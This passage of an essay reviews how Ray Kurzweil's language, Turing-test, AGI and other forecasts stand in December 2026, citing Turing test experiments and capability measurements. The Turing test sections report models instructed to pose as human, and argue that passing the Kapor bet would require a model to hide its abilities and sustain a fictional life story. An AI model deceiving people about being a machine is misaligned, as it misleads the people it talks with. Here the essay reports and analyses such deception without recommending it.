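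Developers with few labelled examples could build on these embeddings. Cer and colleagues tested this by classifying phrases from movie reviews as positive or negative. With 1,000 labelled examples, a classifier using the better version of the encoder was right about 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the best network trained from scratch. That network needed all 67,000 examples to reach similar accuracy. By 2020 the group had extended the encoder to 16 languages, according to the list of Kurzweil's papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research.

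The encoder came in two versions. One averaged the embeddings of words and word pairs, much as Smart Reply had added them up. The other was more accurate and used a design from elsewhere in Google.

### What delivered the goal

That design was the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues published in June 2017, a month after the new Smart Reply reached Gmail. Kurzweil was not among them. A transformer compares each word in a text with the others and adjusts its embedding accordingly, a process called attention. In the Volvo sentence, attention lets the embedding of "his" take in information from "John". The transformer compares each pair of words using a dot product, the same operation that Smart Reply used to match an email with a reply. The drawback is that long texts require a lot of computation, because doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs.

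Kurzweil's group had experimented with some of these ingredients. In a 2017 paper with Kurzweil as last author, Yuanlong Shao and colleagues added a form of attention to a program that wrote its own replies, and trained it on 2.3 billion messages from the web. But the group's best-known products, Smart Reply and Talk to Books, chose from sentences that people had already written. Large language models are transformers trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, so they can write answers that appear in no book.

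Google built one of these models, LaMDA, specifically for conversation. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), it was trained on 1.56 trillion words, including a good deal of informal dialogue. People then rated whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting, and a separate set of tools let it look up facts. This extra work was necessary because predicting the next word isn't enough to make a model good at conversation. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) points out that "that is good" is an acceptable reply to almost anything.

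The reading part of Kurzweil's plan has largely come true. At 500 words to a page, LaMDA's training text comes to about 3 billion pages, 15 times Watson's library. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion word fragments, or more than 20 billion pages, which is within the "tens of billions" he had promised. No system has been trained on "every page of every book", partly because of copyright and partly because many books exist only on paper.

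The planned dialogue between users and the search engine has also come about. Since 2024 Google Search has placed AI-written summaries above many of its results, and in 2025 it added AI Mode, in which you can ask follow-up questions. Both use Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Search Engine Land had noted in 2014 that Google could already handle follow-up questions in a very limited way. You could ask how old Barack Obama was and then "How tall is he?" But Google still shows ordinary search results and ranks pages by many signals besides their meaning, so Kurzweil's hope of basing search entirely on understanding has only partly come true.

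Gemini can easily tell you that Mary now owns the Volvo, and that she wouldn't if John had only lent it to her. Whether this is real understanding depends partly on how you define it. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues proposed a practical standard, that a system shows evidence of understanding when it gives useful responses. Gemini meets that standard far more often than anything Kurzweil's group released, but it can still fail in strange ways. In 2024, Google's summaries advised people to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off, because the system had treated an old Reddit joke as real advice.

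If "encode" meant writing rules about buying and selling, Kurzweil was wrong about how computers would come to understand language, since nobody gave Gemini a rule for ownership. He was right if he meant that a network would learn to represent meaning as numbers. His own group had adopted that approach by 2017, when Henderson and colleagues criticized hand-written rules as brittle and slow to improve. This more generous reading fits his team's work, but it makes the promise much less distinctive, because many other researchers were already working on learned representations in 2014.

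Kurzweil had moved away from running products by 2024, when his title at Google was principal researcher and AI visionary. His clearest connection to Gemini is indirect, through the paper *LaMDA* (2022), which lists him among its dozens of authors, along with Rachel Bernstein, with whom he had announced Talk to Books. Google launched Bard on a version of LaMDA in 2023, soon moved it to newer models, and renamed it Gemini in 2024. Kurzweil therefore had a documented role in the chatbot's first model, but that is not evidence that he helped build the Gemini models that run it now.

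## How the 2029 forecast and the other claims stand in December 2026

Models that came after LaMDA can pass a short Turing test, under far better conditions than the 2014 contest in which Eugene Goostman "passed". Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego released the first solid evidence of this in 2025, and a leading journal published it in 2026. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, then had to pick the person (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Judges who can't tell the two apart will pick the program about half the time. These judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

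In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), judges chatted with one partner at a time. They judged their partner to be human in 54% of chats with GPT-4, an older model, and in 67% of chats with real people.

GPT-4.5 succeeded partly because it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. With only a basic prompt, its score fell to 36%. GPT-4o scored 21%, slightly below the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Nobody thinks ELIZA is more intelligent than GPT-4o, so a short test evidently measures something other than intelligence. In Bergen's view, "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness".

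Longer chats didn't help the judges much. When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%, while ELIZA dropped to 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a longer test in Finnish, expecting a model to do worse because its training data would contain much less Finnish than English. Thirty-six people each questioned a person and GPT-5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. GPT-5.2 wrote its own role-playing prompt from the same description of the experiment that the human players received. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the other player's answers.

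This is good evidence that models no longer need a carefully written persona, but weaker evidence about long conversations, because the judges each asked only about five questions, however long they took. With 36 games, the result is also consistent with judges being able to spot the machine about two-thirds of the time.

### The Kapor bet

The test in Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor is much harder. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The judges then say whether each candidate is human, and rank all four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

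- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank is level with or above that of at least two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitator could fail the second condition. If the judges couldn't tell which candidate was the computer, chance would put it in the bottom half of the ranking in up to half of all trials. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't say whether the computer must pass one or all of them. A computer with an even chance in each trial would pass at least one of three 88% of the time, but all three only 13% of the time.

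Kurzweil can call for a session at any time if he raises the money, and the rules provide for a final one in 2029. There is no sign that anyone has held a session yet. In April 2026, the bet's entry on the Long Bets website, where Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) made their opposing arguments in *Bet 1*, still listed no session or result.

Kapor argued that people learn mostly from having bodies and feelings, and never write most of it down, so judges will be able to identify a machine that has learned only from books. The evidence on this is mixed. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model used climbing slang fluently but was unconvincing about fear and training. In the Finnish test, however, judges who relied on answers about physical surroundings and sensations did no better than chance. Kapor may be right only when the judge has a particular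 experience to ask about.

Kurzweil argued that a machine without fully human intelligence could not use tricks to pass a properly designed test. The ELIZA result doesn't refute him, since he never regarded five minutes as a proper test. But a machine could also be more capable than any person and still fail.

To pass, a computer must hide what it can do. If a judge asks for the same poem in ten languages, a convincing human answer is to refuse. The computer must also keep up a fictional life story for two hours, which Kurzweil thought most people could not do convincingly. Companies train their models to be honest about being machines, and one trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* predicted that nobody would train a model to lie well enough, so Kurzweil would lose "by the letter". The experiments suggest that a prompt can be enough to make a model pass as human in a short chat, but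 nobody has shown that this works for two hours with a judge who knows how these models fail.

Transcripts still contain clues that an AI judge can use to tell humans from machines. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the best AI judge compared pairs of transcripts and identified the conversation between two humans 78% of the time. Kapor can't use an AI judge to win the bet, though, because the rules exclude judges who rely on a computer.

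The available odds date from 2025, before the latest models, and vary widely. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave him 60% in July 2025 in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, and two similar markets listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52% and 55% in November. For a long test with informed judges who are trying to expose the machine, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to 2033.

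### "Everything humans do, only better"

Written language is the strongest case for the forecast. Speech was further behind at the start of 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine.

**Jokes and companionship** are harder to score. Jones said that models with the right prompts can show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans", which supports Kurzweil's prediction that machines would match people in these areas. It doesn't establish the "only better" claim, because a judge's mistake after a short chat doesn't show whether a machine is a better friend.

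Machines still **learn from experience** quite differently from people. A model can use what you told it earlier in a conversation and save notes for later, but its network usually stays the same until the company trains a new version, whereas a new employee gets better at the job every week.

**Expert intellectual work** has moved fastest. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it is doubling every 3.6 months. If that trend lasted through 2029, ten more doublings would take the figure to about 14 years of full-time work.

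Ordinary work is less tidy than benchmark tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's best models succeeded about as often on tasks of more than three working days. OpenAI's rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

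In mathematics, "only better" already fairly describes some results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The best human experts had failed for decades to solve some of these problems, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 didn't require machines to solve them.

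**Seeing** is a surprising weakness by comparison. Google researchers built a test of 544 questions that people find easy, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026). The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly on every repeat and slight variation. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people and found that the gap is closing in some visual tasks. But AI that can prove a famous conjecture still misreads some simple pictures, so it doesn't yet do everything humans do.

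**Physical work** probably has the furthest to go. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. Robots have had a year to improve since then, but the self-driving car is still the most convincing physical machine in wide use.

### The same date, a different definition

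Kurzweil has not changed his date. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he had predicted 2029 for both the Turing test and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which he described as a computer that can do anything a human can. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian report from September 2026, states that he still expects human-level AI in about 2029.

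His definition has become stricter, however. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, he calls it "pretty comprehensive". It requires a machine that can do what an expert in every field can do, which no person can. On the Moonshots podcast early in 2026, he contrasted his date with Elon Musk's prediction of AGI that year. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him saying that "we really won't be convinced in 2026", but that everyone would accept it by 2029. The Lifeboat Foundation's summary of his views describes the Turing test as an inadequate measure of AGI.

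Forecasters usually make their predictions easier as the deadline approaches, so this counts in Kurzweil's favor. But the new definition also suits language models, because it rewards wide knowledge, their great strength, and gives less weight to being funny or expressing love, which he had described in 2013 as the last human advantage. A model could meet the 2026 definition and still fall short of what the Observer interview led readers to expect.

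Kurzweil used to write that merging with machines would multiply our intelligence a billionfold. The headline of his second Observer interview, in 2024, gives a smaller figure, a millionfold by 2045. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI scientist Ray Kurzweil* reproduces the headline.

Other forecasters now give dates both earlier and later than Kurzweil's 2029. Some think AGI has already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that claim from the head of Nvidia in March and noted that nobody agrees on what the term means. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, which wrote down a definition first and gave a median of 2050.

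In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, will start in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is close to Kurzweil on both date and definition in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Later that month Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20% for an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

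| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | by November 2026 | Start of an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Kurzweil | early 2026 | Expert ability in thousands of fields | 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
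| LEAP panel | June 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Full automation includes physical work such as plumbing, and the LEAP definition includes a limit on cost. The LEAP panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results, so its members might give an earlier date now. Kurzweil's date was much earlier than experts generally expected in 2014. It is now near the middle of the published forecasts, though still much earlier than the LEAP median.

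### Was it the computing power?

Kurzweil still bases his confidence on hardware. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports his figure that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computing as it did in 1939. He also says better software multiplies the gain.

Recent evidence suggests that software has contributed more to AI progress than his chart implies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Computing per dollar has doubled every 18 months over the long run, which is a factor of about 1.6 a year. At these rates, over three years algorithms would become roughly 216 times as efficient,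 while computing per dollar would quadruple. Companies have also bought far more hardware, but those purchases depend on investors as well as on the price trend.

Kurzweil's curve is still relevant. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the machines of 1999 could not have trained today's models. But Kurzweil expected much of the software to come from studying the brain. In 2002 he thought it conservative to expect scanners the size of blood cells to be travelling through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years, or by 2027 at the latest. No such scanner exists. If he is right about 2029, it will be partly because engineers developed the software in a way that he had mentioned but not relied on.

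### The smaller claims

Kurzweil's date for longevity escape velocity has slipped to about 2032. In June, Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reported a looser version of the forecast, that aging could stop being a one-way process within about a decade. Most aging researchers see no sign of this in the data. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. Escape velocity would require those gains to speed up enormously. AI might discover the necessary treatments, but doctors would still have to test them on people, which takes years.

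The Observer article called driverless cars "more or less cracked", which was at least several years premature. Waymo, which began as Google's project, now gives more than half a million rides a week. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred the cars from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide.

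In 2014 Kurzweil also hoped that a computer could recreate his father, a musician who died in 1970, from papers Kurzweil had kept. He has since made a chatbot that replies with sentences his father wrote. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* covers his 2024 claims about resurrecting the dead, which suggests he has not given up on the larger idea.

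*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation with much better material, giving a language model access to ten years of one author's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the author and the model, and picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too close to chance to show that they could tell the two apart. In another ten rounds, judges chose between the model and a friend who was also impersonating the author, and picked the model seven times.

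These conversations were about set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the game discouraged questions about shared memories. It is also easier to imitate how someone talks than how they think. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a project that built digital copies of people from more than 500 survey answers each. In new studies, what the copies said or did correlated only weakly (0.20) with what the originals said or did. Kurzweil's father left no message archive, and few people who knew him well are still alive to judge the result.

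| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Longevity escape velocity between 2024 and 2029 | Has not happened; Kurzweil now says about 2032 |
| Driverless cars "more or less cracked" | Premature in 2014; now a large commercial service in some cities, with freeway rides on hold |
| Virtual companions with a visible body | Came true on screens; xAI, Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025 |
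| A computer recreates his father from his papers | A chatbot can quote his father; nobody has recreated him |
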